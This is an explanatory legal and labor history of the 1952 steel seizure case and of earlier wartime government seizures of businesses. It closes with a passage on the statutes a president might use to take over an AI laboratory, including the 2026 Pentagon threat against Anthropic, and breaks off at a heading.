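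His main argument began from the premise that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure. The Selective Service Act and the Defense Production Act allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the president seize plants in labor emergencies and had refused.

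That left the Constitution as the only possible source of authority for the seizure. Black accepted that the "theater of war" might be an expanding idea, but he did not think it could expand enough to let a commander in chief take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. Nor could Truman rely on his duty to see that the laws were faithfully executed, because he was not executing any law. Black pointed out that the order, like a statute, gave reasons for a policy, declared the policy, and authorized an official to make further rules. He concluded that only Congress could adopt such a policy.

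Black's argument is clear, but it leaves presidents little room to act. If every presidential action must rest on a statute or a specific clause of the Constitution, it is hard to see how a president could take property even for a week in a disaster that Congress had not foreseen. Most of the five justices who voted with Black seem to have shared that worry. All five wrote their own opinions. Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but wrote that the separation of powers was "more complicated and flexible" than Black made it appear, and Justice Tom Clark agreed only with the result.

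### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence has had far more influence than Black's opinion. He argued that a president's power is not fixed, and that it rises and falls with what Congress has done on the same subject. He described three situations and gave an example of each:

- **Congress has authorized the action.** The president then has all his own power plus whatever Congress can give him, and his authority is at its greatest. Jackson's example was *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which Roosevelt had banned certain arms sales under a resolution of Congress.
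- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president must rely on his own authority in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where he and Congress may share power or nobody is sure who holds it. Here the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. Lincoln suspended the right to challenge imprisonment in court when the Constitution did not say who could do so, and Congress later approved.
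- **The action conflicts with what Congress wants.** The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the subject is his alone and Congress has no say in it. When Roosevelt dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission for reasons Congress had not allowed, the Court ruled against him.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where the president's power is at its lowest ebb. The government admitted that Congress had not authorized the seizure. Congress had also already dealt with seizure or strikes in the Selective Service Act, the Defense Production Act and the Taft-Hartley Act, and Truman had followed none of them.

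The scheme leaves judges plenty of room to disagree, especially about how to read a refusal by Congress. When members voted down the 1947 amendment, they may have meant to forbid such seizures, in which case Truman was defying Congress. Or they may have meant only to avoid authorizing seizures in advance, which would put him in the "zone of twilight," where the president's authority is uncertain.

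As Roosevelt's attorney general in 1941, Jackson had publicly defended the seizure of a strikebound aircraft plant, North American Aviation, and the government now quoted him. He thought that case was different, and wrote that in any event a judge should not treat an advocate's statements as law, even if the judge had been that advocate.

### The other concurrences and Vinson's dissent

Frankfurter relied mainly on the 1947 debate. He thought a long, unbroken practice by presidents, which Congress knew about and never questioned, could help show what executive power included. But he found only three earlier seizures comparable to this one, all between June and December 1941, and did not think three in six months established such a practice.

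Justice William Douglas argued that only Congress could authorize the seizure, because the government must pay for what it takes and only Congress can raise the money. Burton held that Truman should have used the procedures Congress had provided, but did not decide what a president could do in response to an invasion or an attack.

Clark, who had been Truman's attorney general, went furthest in the government's direction. He believed a president had extensive power in a grave emergency, but had to follow any procedure Congress had laid down for dealing with it. He drew this rule from *Little v. Barreme* (1804). In that case, Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, the president had ordered the seizure of ships sailing from them as well, and the captain who obeyed had to pay damages. Clark observed that the government had not even tried to use section 18 of the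 Selective Service Act, so the statement in Youngstown's complaint that it had received no orders under that section became relevant.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He described the war in Korea, the country's treaty obligations and the defense officials' affidavits, which the companies had not contradicted. Presidents since Washington had acted first in emergencies and reported to Congress afterward. Truman had done the same, and had said he would accept whatever Congress decided. In Vinson's view, Truman was preventing the breakdown of defense programs Congress had approved until Congress could act. Vinson found no statute that forbade this, and nothing in the facts to support talk of unlimited power.

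This argument was much stronger than Baldridge's. Its weakest point was what should happen if Congress did nothing. Truman wrote to Congress on April 9 and April 21, but eight weeks after the seizure Congress had passed no law approving or ending it. If a president could continue a seizure whenever Congress failed to act, Congress would always have to pass a bill to stop him, and he could veto it.

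### How the two sides used Montgomery Ward

On the first morning, Wilson, arguing for the companies, told Judge Holtzoff that the Montgomery Ward case had involved the War Labor Disputes Act, which had since "gone out of existence". Even if Roosevelt's seizure had been lawful, it had relied on a statute that Truman no longer had.

With the Act gone, the government's lawyers had to rely on an argument like Attorney General Francis Biddle's second ground in the 1944 case, based on the same three clauses of Article II. Biddle had limited his reasoning to wartime, but Baldridge told Pine that the power existed in "peace time, technical war time, or actual war time".

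Frankfurter followed Wilson's distinction when he counted earlier seizures. He left out all those after June 1943, including both Montgomery Ward seizures, because from then on Roosevelt could cite a statute.

*United States v. Russell*, the Civil War steamer case, was cited on both sides of the seizure question. Judge Philip Sullivan, who was thinking of department stores, stressed its requirement of immediate danger when he ruled for Montgomery Ward in 1945. In the steel case, Baldridge drew Pine's attention to it, and Edgerton and the other appeals judges, who were thinking of ammunition for Korea, quoted it at length when they granted the stay.

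The lawsuits ended differently largely because the government could not hand back the steel mills in 1952 without setting off the strike it had seized them to prevent. It had twice avoided a final ruling on Montgomery Ward by handing back the stores, but this time it had to keep the mills and accept a ruling.

### What the Court did not decide

The decision left Congress free to authorize the seizure of steel mills. Black wrote that the power of Congress to adopt such a policy was "beyond question", and that it could authorize the taking of private property for public use. Jackson wrote that if a president seized property under an act of Congress, judges should give him the strongest presumption in his favor, and the owner would have a heavy burden in challenging the seizure. *Youngstown* therefore offers little help to a company fighting a seizure under a valid statute. The company would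 have to argue, as Montgomery Ward did, that the statute does not cover its business or that the government has not met the statute's conditions.

The Court also left some of the constitutional question open. Only Black and Douglas wrote as if a president could never take a business without a statute. The other four in the majority relied to some degree on what Congress had already done about strikes and seizures, and the three dissenters would have upheld this seizure. If a future president faced a sudden danger that no law addressed, *Youngstown* would not clearly forbid him to act.

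The justices also did not decide what the government owed the companies for the eight weeks it had held their mills, or what wages the steelworkers should get. The union had been waiting for a decision on wages since December, and when the Court ruled on June 2, it was free to strike.

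## After the ruling: the strike, the threat of a second seizure and the settlement

The Supreme Court ruled at noon on Monday, June 2, 1952. Truman returned the mills to the companies that afternoon, and within hours the steelworkers were on strike. When a reporter asked Truman soon afterward when he could comment on the decision, he answered "Never," according to the American Presidency Project.

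### Fifty-three days without steel

*Analysis of Work Stoppages During 1952* (Herlihy, Tabroff and Willis, 1953) counted 560,000 steelworkers directly idled. About 30,000 iron-ore miners also walked out. The Associated Press called it a 53-day strike and *Time* called it a 55-day strike. They probably differed because the two sides agreed on July 24 but the union kept its members out until July 26, when the ore miners settled too. *Time* put the loss at 23.8 million man-days, about two-fifths of all the time Americans lost to strikes that year. These figures leave out people in other industries who lost work because their employers ran out of steel.

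In April, Truman had warned that a shutdown would soon stop arms production. By mid-June, plants making tanks, military trucks and mortar shells had closed or cut their shifts. Truman said on June 19 that the strike was seriously affecting defense production, that Ford had cut back and that Chrysler expected to (Truman Library, *The President's News Conference*, 1952). In July, the Secretary of Defense warned that the defense program was "grinding to a halt". Herlihy and colleagues report that the steel shortage closed the Army's largest shell-producing plant.

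Truman was therefore right about the danger, though the largest shell plant kept running for about seven weeks, longer than his April broadcast had suggested. Both sides also tried to avoid blame for depriving the troops of supplies. When talks failed on June 9, they promised to cooperate in producing what the forces in combat needed, and a limited number of strikers later returned to finish urgent orders. Truman warned that this could not meet all the needs of the defense program, which also required steel for new plants and atomic energy installations.

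### Congress refuses a seizure law

Truman asked Congress on June 10 for the seizure power the Court had ruled he lacked. The Truman Library (1952) text of his speech describes a temporary seizure law with special boards to work out fair compensation for owners and workers. Companies would risk getting less than their normal profits, and workers less than they thought they deserved, so both would have a reason to settle.

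Truman offered Congress a second option, a Taft-Hartley-type injunction without the usual board of inquiry, but advised against it. He thought it would leave the companies with "nothing to lose and everything to gain" by delay. That fairly described what had happened in May, when the Supreme Court froze wages and the White House talks collapsed.

Truman reminded Congress that Justice Jackson had written of how easily and quickly it could grant emergency powers. The Senate soon voted down a seizure bill of the kind Truman wanted, 47 to 32, and rejected two other seizure proposals. It then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft-Hartley Act.

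He declined, and on June 19 he told reporters that Congress "can't tell me what to do", since the Act permitted an injunction but did not require one. He also doubted that the strikers would obey an injunction, as coal miners had stayed out despite one in 1950. Still, his refusal left the country with neither a seizure nor an injunction, and an injunction might have produced up to 80 days of steel.

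### The big companies hold the line against the union shop

By June 9 the two sides were close on money, by the companies' count. In *Demand for Compulsory Union Membership Still Bars Settlement of Steel Strike* (1952), an advertisement they ran in the Torrance Herald in July, the companies described their offer of an average raise of 16 cents an hour as the best in the industry's history. They blamed the strike on the union shop, which they said would give union leaders monopoly power over jobs in steel. The union calculated the raise at 13.3 cents and said that wages and benefits, as well as the union shop, still divided the two sides.

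The union bargained with the industry as a whole while also trying to settle with companies one by one. Lukens Steel settled on June 11. On June 23 Bethlehem, one of the largest producers, reached a tentative agreement, but it withdrew under pressure from the other big companies. Pittsburgh Steel, a smaller firm, signed four days later.

Five of the six largest steel companies (U.S. Steel, Republic, Jones & Laughlin, Youngstown and Inland) had good reason to stop the sixth, Bethlehem, from settling alone. If Bethlehem had accepted a union shop and reopened, it could have sold steel to customers who badly needed it while its rivals were shut down, and those rivals would have struggled to persuade their own workers that the same clause was intolerable. A small firm's settlement did less damage, but several small firms that settled could still have taken business from the companies that held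 out.

On July 3 all the companies still holding out pledged not to grant a union shop. The same day Truman told reporters that many companies were ready to settle but that others were pressing them not to, which he called "a conspiracy against the public interest" (Truman Library 1952). Truman had an interest in blaming the companies, but Bethlehem's reversal supports his account. The union then filed unfair labor practice charges and threatened an antitrust suit against the six, so the solidarity that had helped the companies in bargaining also exposed them to a new kind of lawsuit.

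On July 17 another small steelmaker settled. The six largest companies never split publicly, but they could not keep the rest of the industry with them.

### How section 18 worked

While the companies held out, the government prepared to seize mills again, this time under a statute. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 set out a sequence:

1. The president decided that national security required prompt delivery of goods that Congress had authorized for the armed forces or the atomic energy program.
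2. A government agency placed an order with a company able to produce them, and told the company that the order came under section 18.
3. The company had to put that order ahead of its other work and fill it on time.
4. If the company refused or failed to do so, the president could take possession of the plant and run it, paying fair compensation.

The word "failed" mattered in a strike because a company whose workers had walked out might be willing to fill the order but unable to, and that was enough to expose its plant to seizure.

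Section 18 was common knowledge well before June. Another Truman Library (1952) transcript records a reporter asking Truman on May 1 whether the Selective Service Act didn't specifically cover the seizure of steel plants. But in April Truman wanted to prevent a strike, and section 18 could not have done that. The mills were still running, and Youngstown, by its own account, had no section 18 order to fill. Truman would have had to place orders, let the strike begin, wait for the companies to miss their deadlines, and only then take the mills to end the stoppage.

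That objection disappeared once the strike began. The government started placing direct orders for steel on June 12. At a news conference that afternoon, a reporter asked Truman whether he planned to use the Selective Service Act in the steel dispute, and he said "No" (Truman Library transcript, 1952). He may still have been undecided, since he seems to have settled on section 18 only in mid-June. Or he may have wanted the orders in place before anyone discussed them.

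### Did the threat produce the settlement?

The threat became public on July 19, when the New York Times predicted that Truman would use section 18 in the coming week. Herlihy and colleagues describe the reported plan as a partial seizure, which fits a law limited to military and atomic needs. Even a partial seizure would have worried the companies, because they could no longer argue that Truman was acting without a statute, and the government might again try to set wages in the plants it took.

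Talks resumed the day after the report and broke down a day later, so the threat was not enough by itself. On July 15 Roger Putnam, the economic stabilization chief, had also offered a larger price increase if the strike ended quickly, but the talks collapsed the next day over the union shop.

After the Army's shell plant closed, Truman called Philip Murray, the union's president, and Benjamin Fairless of U.S. Steel to the White House on July 24. He told both men to settle by the next morning and warned Fairless that if they didn't, he would take steps Fairless would not like. They reached an agreement before five that afternoon.

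The warning probably referred to section 18, and it was credible because the government had been placing the necessary orders for six weeks. The threat most likely gave the companies a deadline. But other pressures grew in the same few days, including the shell plant's closure and the smaller companies' separate deals, and it is impossible to say which one led Fairless to settle. The threat also does not easily explain why Murray gave up a full union shop. He may have done so because his members had gone without pay for more than seven weeks.

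### What each side got

The companies had made no wage offer when bargaining began in late 1951. Herlihy and colleagues give the later positions, and the companies' advertisement confirms the June offer. The figure for the final raise is an estimate, calculated by subtracting benefits worth a little more than 5 cents an hour from the Associated Press's total of 21 cents.

| | Board, March 20 | Companies, early April | Companies, June 9 | Settlement, July 24 |
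|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly raise | 12½ cents, rising to 17½ by January 1953 | 9 cents | 16 cents on average (13.3 by the union's count) | About 16 cents on average |
| Backdated to | January 1 | March 1 | April 1 | March 1 |
| Union membership | Union shop | Existing rules | Existing rules | New workers must apply to join but can withdraw |

The union won nearly the wages the Board had recommended. The Board's raises would have come in stages, so its plan and the settlement paid almost the same over the whole of 1952. From January 1953 the Board's plan would have paid about a cent and a half more. The companies added little to the benefits in their April offer, which already included six paid holidays and a third week of vacation after 15 years. Herlihy and colleagues' list of the main terms does not include the extra pay for Sunday work that the Board had recommended.

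The union clause was a compromise. New workers had to apply for membership when hired, but could cancel in writing between their 15th and 30th days, and existing nonmembers did not have to join. Murray could expect most new workers to stay in because leaving took some effort, and the companies could still say that nobody had to belong to a union to keep a job. The arrangement resembled the War Labor Board's escape period of 1942.

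The government also let the companies raise the price of ordinary carbon steel by $5.20 a ton, and the average price of all steel by $5.65. They had wanted about $12 to cover the Board's terms. *Why Talks in the Steel Wage Dispute are Stalled* (1952), an April advertisement in the Torrance Herald, said those terms would add more than $1 billion a year to the companies' costs. But the companies got almost twice the $2.84 that the law already allowed, which price officials had earlier refused to exceed. If a ton took about twenty hours of labor, as U.S. Steel had estimated, the 21-cent package cost about $4.20 a ton. The $2.81 beyond what the law already allowed covered two-thirds of that, but only a third if the companies were right that their suppliers' bills would rise by as much as their wages.

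### What the court victory was worth

The companies did better financially in the last month of the seizure than in the two months after they won. In May their mills ran at the old wage rates, which the Supreme Court had frozen, but in June and July most of them produced nothing. By early July the companies estimated that almost 11 million tons of steel had been lost since April.

The same advertisement estimated that the strike had also cost each steelworker about $500 in wages, with almost three weeks still to run. A 16-cent hourly raise was worth roughly $330 a year at forty hours a week. If the companies' figures for their June 9 offer were correct, holding out after that date gained the workers the new union clause and one more month of back pay, worth less than $30.

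The ruling stopped Sawyer from imposing a raise, and it let the companies bargain over the union shop instead of risking that the government would impose one. They also gained when Congress replaced the Wage Stabilization Board with a new one that had no power to recommend settlements in labor disputes. But the companies still paid wages close to the old Board's figure, because the ruling did not affect the union's ability to strike. Judged by the 1952 contract alone, the victory was probably not worth eight weeks of lost production.

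The argument for the ruling's longer-term value rests on its effect on presidential power. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v Sawyer (1952)* calls the decision one of the great modern constitutional cases because it helped restore a balance among the branches that the Depression and the war had upset. Truman's conduct supports this view. He gave up the mills the day of the ruling, said he would abide by it and asked Congress for a new law. When Congress refused, he did not seize the mills again, even as arms plants closed.

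Robert Higgs, writing for the Independent Institute, thinks the ruling did not significantly check emergency powers. He notes that few of the justices rejected inherent power outright and that several wrote favorably about emergency authority. He concludes that the Court was settling how officials in the three branches compete with one another, and that private property remained as vulnerable as before.

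Higgs goes too far if he means that the ruling changed little for presidents, since Truman plainly felt bound by it even though he badly wanted the mills back. He also writes that Truman did not ask Congress to authorize the seizure, which is true of the days before it but omits his messages in April and his request in June. But Higgs is right that the owners had won little protection. Within two weeks of losing in the Supreme Court, Truman had found a statute he could use against the same companies, and the government was already placing orders that could have led it to seize their mills again.

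## How other defiant companies fared

Sewell Avery and the steel executives are well known because they fought seizure, unlike most employers in their position. Willcox and Landis found that the government often named a seized company's president or another executive as its manager. The exceptions were companies that had defied the government. They listed Montgomery Ward, the S. A. Woods Machine Company of Boston, and the Toledo, Peoria and Western Railroad in Illinois among the most notorious.

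### How often the employer was the one refusing

When workers had caused the trouble, Roosevelt usually ordered the Army or Navy to let management carry on "to the maximum degree possible". He left that instruction out of his orders when an employer had disobeyed the War Labor Board.

A seizure of the first kind could be short and painless for the owners. In September 1944 the Army took over Cleveland Graphite Bronze after a strike, under an order that kept the managers in their jobs. The Army left after two months, and federal conciliators eventually decided the dispute in the company's favor, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*. The railroads also did well when Truman seized them in May 1948. A federal judge forbade the unions to strike, while the companies kept running the trains and collecting the profits. The unions demanded that the government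 take the revenue too, since it had taken control of the employees.

According to Justice Frankfurter's table, the government imposed maintenance of membership in twelve of the 43 wartime seizures that followed the War Labor Disputes Act, so an employer's refusal probably led to at least a quarter of them. The share may well be higher, because employers also defied the Board over wages and other terms. Blackman's appendix on contested rulings covers 49 of his 71 seizures, but that figure isn't a count of defiant companies because unions contested rulings too.

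An employer could refuse the Board's terms and then, once the government had seized the plant, run it quietly as operating manager. The heads of S. A. Woods and the Toledo, Peoria and Western both refused the terms, and neither went on to run his company for the government.

### S. A. Woods: the Army brings in another company

S. A. Woods had made woodworking machinery since the 1850s. By 1942 it also had a plant for electric motors and a new one for artillery shells, and a CIO union represented about 1,000 of its employees. HUB History's podcast episode *When the US Army Invaded South Boston* tells the story, quoting at length from *Industrialists in Olive Drab*, John Ohly's history of the Army's seizures.

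On August 1, 1942, the War Labor Board unanimously ordered the company to accept maintenance of membership and the arbitration of disputes under its contract. Harry Dodge, the company's president, had already agreed to some wage increases, so he too was fighting mainly over the union's standing. He called the order illegal and invited the Board to sue him, promising to help it get a quick decision from the Supreme Court. The Board declined. The union never went on strike, because the Board had assured it that the government would use all its powers to enforce the order.

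About 200 military police took over the factory on the evening of August 19. Major Ralph Gow, who had been a production manager in industry, was in charge. Dodge told him he would cooperate fully if the Army took only the shell plant, but would oppose it by every means if it took the other two as well. Gow at first took just the shell plant and the company's records, but the next morning the War Department took everything. Dodge called this "punitive" and pointed out that the other plants bargained separately and had no part in the dispute. On August 21 the Army expelled him and his general manager.

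The government had turned a partly cooperative owner into an enemy in two days. It may have had no choice, since Ohly implies that the plants depended on one another in ways Gow didn't yet understand, but nobody seems to have tested Dodge's offer.

In meetings over the next few days, the company's representatives argued about access to records, employee insurance and payment for inventory. Government officials, who were judging an opponent, concluded that Dodge meant to fight for a long time and was preparing a suit for damages. Dodge did later sue. Gow began putting his own name on the company's invoices and looking for somebody else to run the factory.

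The War Department chose the Murray Company, a small Texas maker of cotton-processing machinery, after checking with the union that the company treated labor well. The government condemned the Woods properties, using its legal power to take property for public use in return for payment, and then rented the plant and machinery to Murray. Murray signed a contract with the union containing all the Board's terms. The troops left in mid-October, eight weeks after they arrived.

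This was a neater solution than the Army found at Montgomery Ward, where it had to put its own officers into the stores. But Murray was obliged to run the woodworking business only as long as it also had shell contracts. The Army's ordnance officers could soon get all their shells more cheaply elsewhere and repeatedly proposed dropping the contracts. The contracts continued anyway because the lumber industry badly needed Woods machines and spare parts, and if Murray left, the only practical alternative was to return the factory to Dodge, which would probably have caused a strike.

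They ended on June 30, 1945, after Germany's surrender, when the government's lease on the property also ran out. Murray had two months to clear the plant, and by then Japan had surrendered too. Dodge got his company back after three years and ran it until he died in 1957. He sued the government in federal court and eventually won $889,743.73.

### The Toledo, Peoria and Western: 42 months under federal managers

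George McNear owned the Toledo, Peoria and Western, a railroad with 239 miles of track and 18 locomotives. He objected to what railroad managers called featherbedding, meaning work rules that made them pay for more labor than they thought a job needed. After long negotiations with the unions failed, he refused arbitration, and his train crews struck on December 28, 1941.

The War Labor Board ordered arbitration in February 1942. The employees agreed and McNear again refused, according to the seizure order Roosevelt issued on March 21. Roosevelt put the railroad under the Office of Defense Transportation, which coordinated wartime shipping. The office sent John Barriger, one of its senior officials, to run the railroad as federal manager in McNear's place.

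Barriger rehired all the strikers, kept the men McNear had hired in their place and stopped challenging the work rules. TIME's *Featherbedridden McNear* reported that the railroad took in $210,000 in April, twice its January total but still less than a year earlier. McNear refused to attend the arbitration. The arbitrator then made an award that TIME said would cost the railroad another $3,200 a month, which was about 1.5 percent of its April revenue. That was little compared with the loss of the railroad, but McNear presumably cared more about who set the work rules than about the cost of the award.

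A year later McNear used federal records to compare the government's management with his own. The government employed 48.8 percent more people and paid 35.3 percent more in compensation, but ran only 3.3 percent more train-miles than he had in his last year (TIME printed the figures). The comparison favors McNear, since Barriger had deliberately kept two sets of workers. Still, it suggests that the government secured labor peace partly by accepting inefficiency that a private owner would have had to pay for himself.

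McNear also went to court. The U.S. District Court's *Toledo, P. & W. R. R. v. Stover* (1945) sets out his arguments:

- A 1916 law let the president take over railroads in wartime "through the Secretary of War", but Roosevelt had used a different agency.
- Roosevelt seized all the country's railroads in December 1943, and three weeks later the Secretary of War decided the government no longer needed them. McNear thought this ended the earlier seizure of his railroad as well, but the Army handed it back to the Office of Defense Transportation.
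- The government had paid him nothing since March 1942 and was planning improvements to his property without his consent.

The first two arguments were technical. Congress had plainly meant to let presidents seize railroads in wartime, and McNear's labor dispute was no closer to a settlement in January 1944 than before the national seizure. The third was more serious, because an owner who goes unpaid for two years is financing the government's use of his property. The government answered that McNear could sue for compensation in the Court of Claims.

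In July 1944 a judge refused to stop the improvements, and McNear's suit did not get his railroad back. *Executive Order 9572* (Truman, 1945) restated the government's legal basis for holding the railroad, citing the 1916 law and the First War Powers Act of 1941, which let presidents move functions between agencies.

The government returned the railroad in October 1945 after holding it for 42 months, and the union men struck at once. McNear refused to negotiate and said he would rather see the railroad and himself go broke, according to TIME's *Afternoon in Gridley*. The violence grew when he tried to run trains during the strike, and TIME reported that shotgun fire killed two strikers.

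Nineteen of the railroad's customers then sued. TIME's *Railroads Signal Victory* reported that a judge appointed a receiver, an outsider who runs a business on a court's behalf, even though the company was "highly solvent". An appeals court reversed the appointment but ordered the railroad to maintain its service and the strikers not to interfere.

The strike lasted 19 months. An attacker killed McNear with a shotgun in 1947, and the employees went back to work under what Trains' *Toledo, Peoria and Western strike ends* called "a new and cooperative management".

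### Air Associates: the Army gets a president fired

Air Associates made military aircraft parts in Bendix, New Jersey. Its president, F. Leroy Hill, had spent months in a bitter dispute with a CIO union and, in Roosevelt's view, had flouted federal mediators. In October 1941, before Pearl Harbor, 2,100 soldiers took over the plant, TIME reported. Roosevelt cited no statute for the seizure, one of three that Frankfurter later thought comparable to Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

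The Army then told the directors that it would return the plant only if they fired Hill and a vice president, and they did. TIME called it the first time since the defense program began that the government had "kicked out" a private company's management over a labor dispute. The method worked because getting the plant back mattered more to the directors than keeping Hill. It would have failed at Montgomery Ward, where shareholders re-elected Avery the day after soldiers carried him out, and McNear had no independent owners above him whom the government could pressure.

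### The cases side by side

| | Legal ground | Managers' conduct | Workers' side | Who ran the business | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. A. Woods, 1942 | No specific statute, then condemnation | President offered to give up one plant, then fought | Accepted the Board's order, no strike | Army officers, then the Murray Company | 3 years | Union terms under Murray; $889,743.73 for the owners |
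| Toledo, Peoria and Western, 1942 | 1916 wartime transport law | Owner refused to take part and sued | On strike, accepted arbitration | Federal managers | 42 months | New strike as soon as the owner returned |
| Montgomery Ward, April 1944 | War Labor Disputes Act (disputed) and the Constitution | Refused to cooperate | Struck, but had gone back to work | Commerce Department, largely in name | 13 days | Union won its election, but the company kept resisting its terms |
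| Montgomery Ward, December 1944 | War Labor Disputes Act (disputed) and the Constitution | Refused, but ran the unseized stores | On strike | Army officers | Almost 10 months | Company cancelled the union terms and kept the raises |
| Steel companies, 1952 | Inherent power, no statute | Ran the mills under protest and sued | Accepted the Board's terms, put off a strike | Company presidents | 8 weeks | Seizure ruled illegal, then a strike and a compromise |

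### What explains the different results

The long seizures lasted as long as they did partly because the owners kept defying the government, but at least as much because of when they began. Roosevelt had ordered the S. A. Woods plant returned once it would be "privately operated in a manner consistent with the war effort", and Dodge would not accept the Board's terms. An owner who gave way could expect to get his plant back much sooner, as the directors of Air Associates did. But the government gave up S. A. Woods, the Toledo, Peoria and Western and the Montgomery Ward stores within about three months of one another, around the end of the war, so those seized earlier were held longer. If Dodge had defied the Board in 1944 instead of 1942, the seizure of his plant would probably have lasted about as long as Avery's second one.

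The size of each business and the skill needed to run it plausibly explain who ran it. A federal transport agency could find somebody to manage 18 locomotives, and a maker of cotton machinery could take over a machine shop. Finding new managers for most of the steel industry would have been harder. The steel presidents agreed to serve, so the government never found out whether it could have managed without them. Because they were both valuable to the government and willing to cooperate, this case can't show which of the two kept them in their offices.

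The steel companies' victory is the only one in the table, so it is impossible to separate the effect of their executives' good behavior from that of the law and the state of the war. The executives obeyed and sued, kept their jobs, and won in eight weeks, while Dodge and McNear lost control for years and Hill lost his job. But the steel companies also had the best legal case, because Congress had turned down a seizure power in 1947 and there was no declared war. A missing statute was not enough by itself, since Roosevelt had no specific one for seizing S. A. Woods either, and the government kept that company for three years. In 1942, however, the country was in a declared war, and the government then condemned the property, which gave it a more ordinary legal claim.

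An owner who defied the government kept his right to be paid, as Dodge's award shows. Condemnation probably helped Dodge, because it treated the government as a tenant who owed money for the property. McNear had no such arrangement and was still complaining in 1944 that he had received nothing.

What happened after the government left depended mostly on the union's strength. Avery could cancel the union's terms because his workers were in a poor position to strike again over them. McNear's workers would stay out for a year and a half, and the steelworkers' union could close most of the industry. None of the three seizures settled the dispute that caused it.

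All these companies are also unusual because they held out until soldiers or federal managers arrived. Tables of seizures omit employers who gave in beforehand. Undersecretary of War Patterson sent Dodge a telegram on August 18, 1942, the day before the government seized S. A. Woods. If Dodge had yielded, few people would now remember the company.

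## The legal grounds for taking over an AI laboratory today

The steel companies beat Truman in 1952 largely because he had no statute to rely on. A president who wanted to take over an AI laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic could try several statutes, though Congress wrote all of them with other businesses in mind. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to give its orders priority. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, now 50 U.S.C. 3816, lets it seize a plant that fails to fill a compulsory order. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president freeze property and forbid transactions in response to a foreign threat. If none of these applied, the president would have to claim inherent power, as Truman did.

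Montgomery Ward's case depended on whether a shop engaged in "production", and each of these laws raises a similar question for a laboratory. The government might want a model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. It might want to control a training run, the long computation that produces those weights, or the data center where the computation takes place. It might also want the laboratory to stop. The table compares each legal ground with these possible aims and with Justice Jackson's categories, which rank a president's power by whether Congress has authorized an action, left it open or opposed it.

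| Ground | Does it cover a model? | A training run? | A data center? | Could it stop a laboratory? | Jackson's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Probably | Disputed | Yes | Perhaps, by diverting its computers | Authorized, if the order stays within the Act |
| Section 18 | Doubtful | Doubtful | Only if it can produce what the armed forces ordered | No | Authorized, if the president follows every step |
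| IEEPA | Only foreign interests in it | Only foreign interests in it | Only foreign interests in it | Only its foreign dealings | Opposed, if he used it to seize an American-owned company |
| Inherent power | No text to apply | No text to apply | No text to apply | Unsettled | Open or opposed |

### What remains of the Defense Production Act

Truman had two powers under this Act that a president no longer has, one to requisition property and another to settle labor disputes. Congress let both expire when it first renewed the Act in 1953, and kept only three of the seven original titles, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The power to compel companies survives in Title I, which doesn't allow the government to take possession of a business. A president could use Title I to order work from a laboratory, but not to install a federal manager.

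Even Title I is temporary, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that Congress then extended most of the Act to September 30, 2026, while a few provisions never expire. A stopgap budget law, whose text appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11, 2026. President Donald Trump signed it on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). In October his administration turned to the Act again to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. A pending bill would renew the Act for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

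During a lapse, Title I would not support a new order to a laboratory. The president would have to find another statute or defend the order as Truman defended his.

While Title I is in force, it gives the president two kinds of power, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). The first, priority, lets the government get ahead of other customers for something a company already sells. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. The second is much broader. The president can "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by anyone he finds able to carry them out, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. Officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits.

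The Defense Production Act's terms reach much further than "manufacture, production, or mining", the wording at issue in the Montgomery Ward case. The Act defines facilities to include nearly all buildings except farms, churches and private homes, so it clearly covers data centers. Access to a model is a service in the ordinary sense of the word, and the Act's definition of services also includes developing a "critical technology item", which could describe a training run. President Joe Biden used the Act to require AI companies to report on their training and testing, but he relied on a separate title about gathering information, and Trump later rescinded his order.

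A laboratory would therefore gain little by arguing, as Montgomery Ward did, that its whole business falls outside the statute, and would do better to challenge the particular demand.

### The Pentagon threatens to use the Act against Anthropic

The government came close to testing these powers in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and its contract with the Pentagon prohibited both. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted all the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use".

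Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials gave the company until Friday to accept that demand. If it refused, they might declare it a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to use its software without its agreement. Some experts told the Associated Press that such a use of the Act would be unprecedented (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

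Anthropic did not give in. The legal-affairs site Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to a supply-chain risk designation and a government-wide ban. The Pentagon never issued an order under the Act, so no court had to decide what the Act allowed.

James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, has observed that the mere availability of such a power can be enough to make a company agree, but Anthropic did not. Truman's section 18 threat in 1952 was backed by six weeks of government orders, while Hegseth had given Anthropic three days and had placed no order. Hegseth was also threatening to call the company a security risk while preparing to argue that the military could not do without it, positions Rozenshtein found hard to reconcile.

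### New terms for an old product, or a new product

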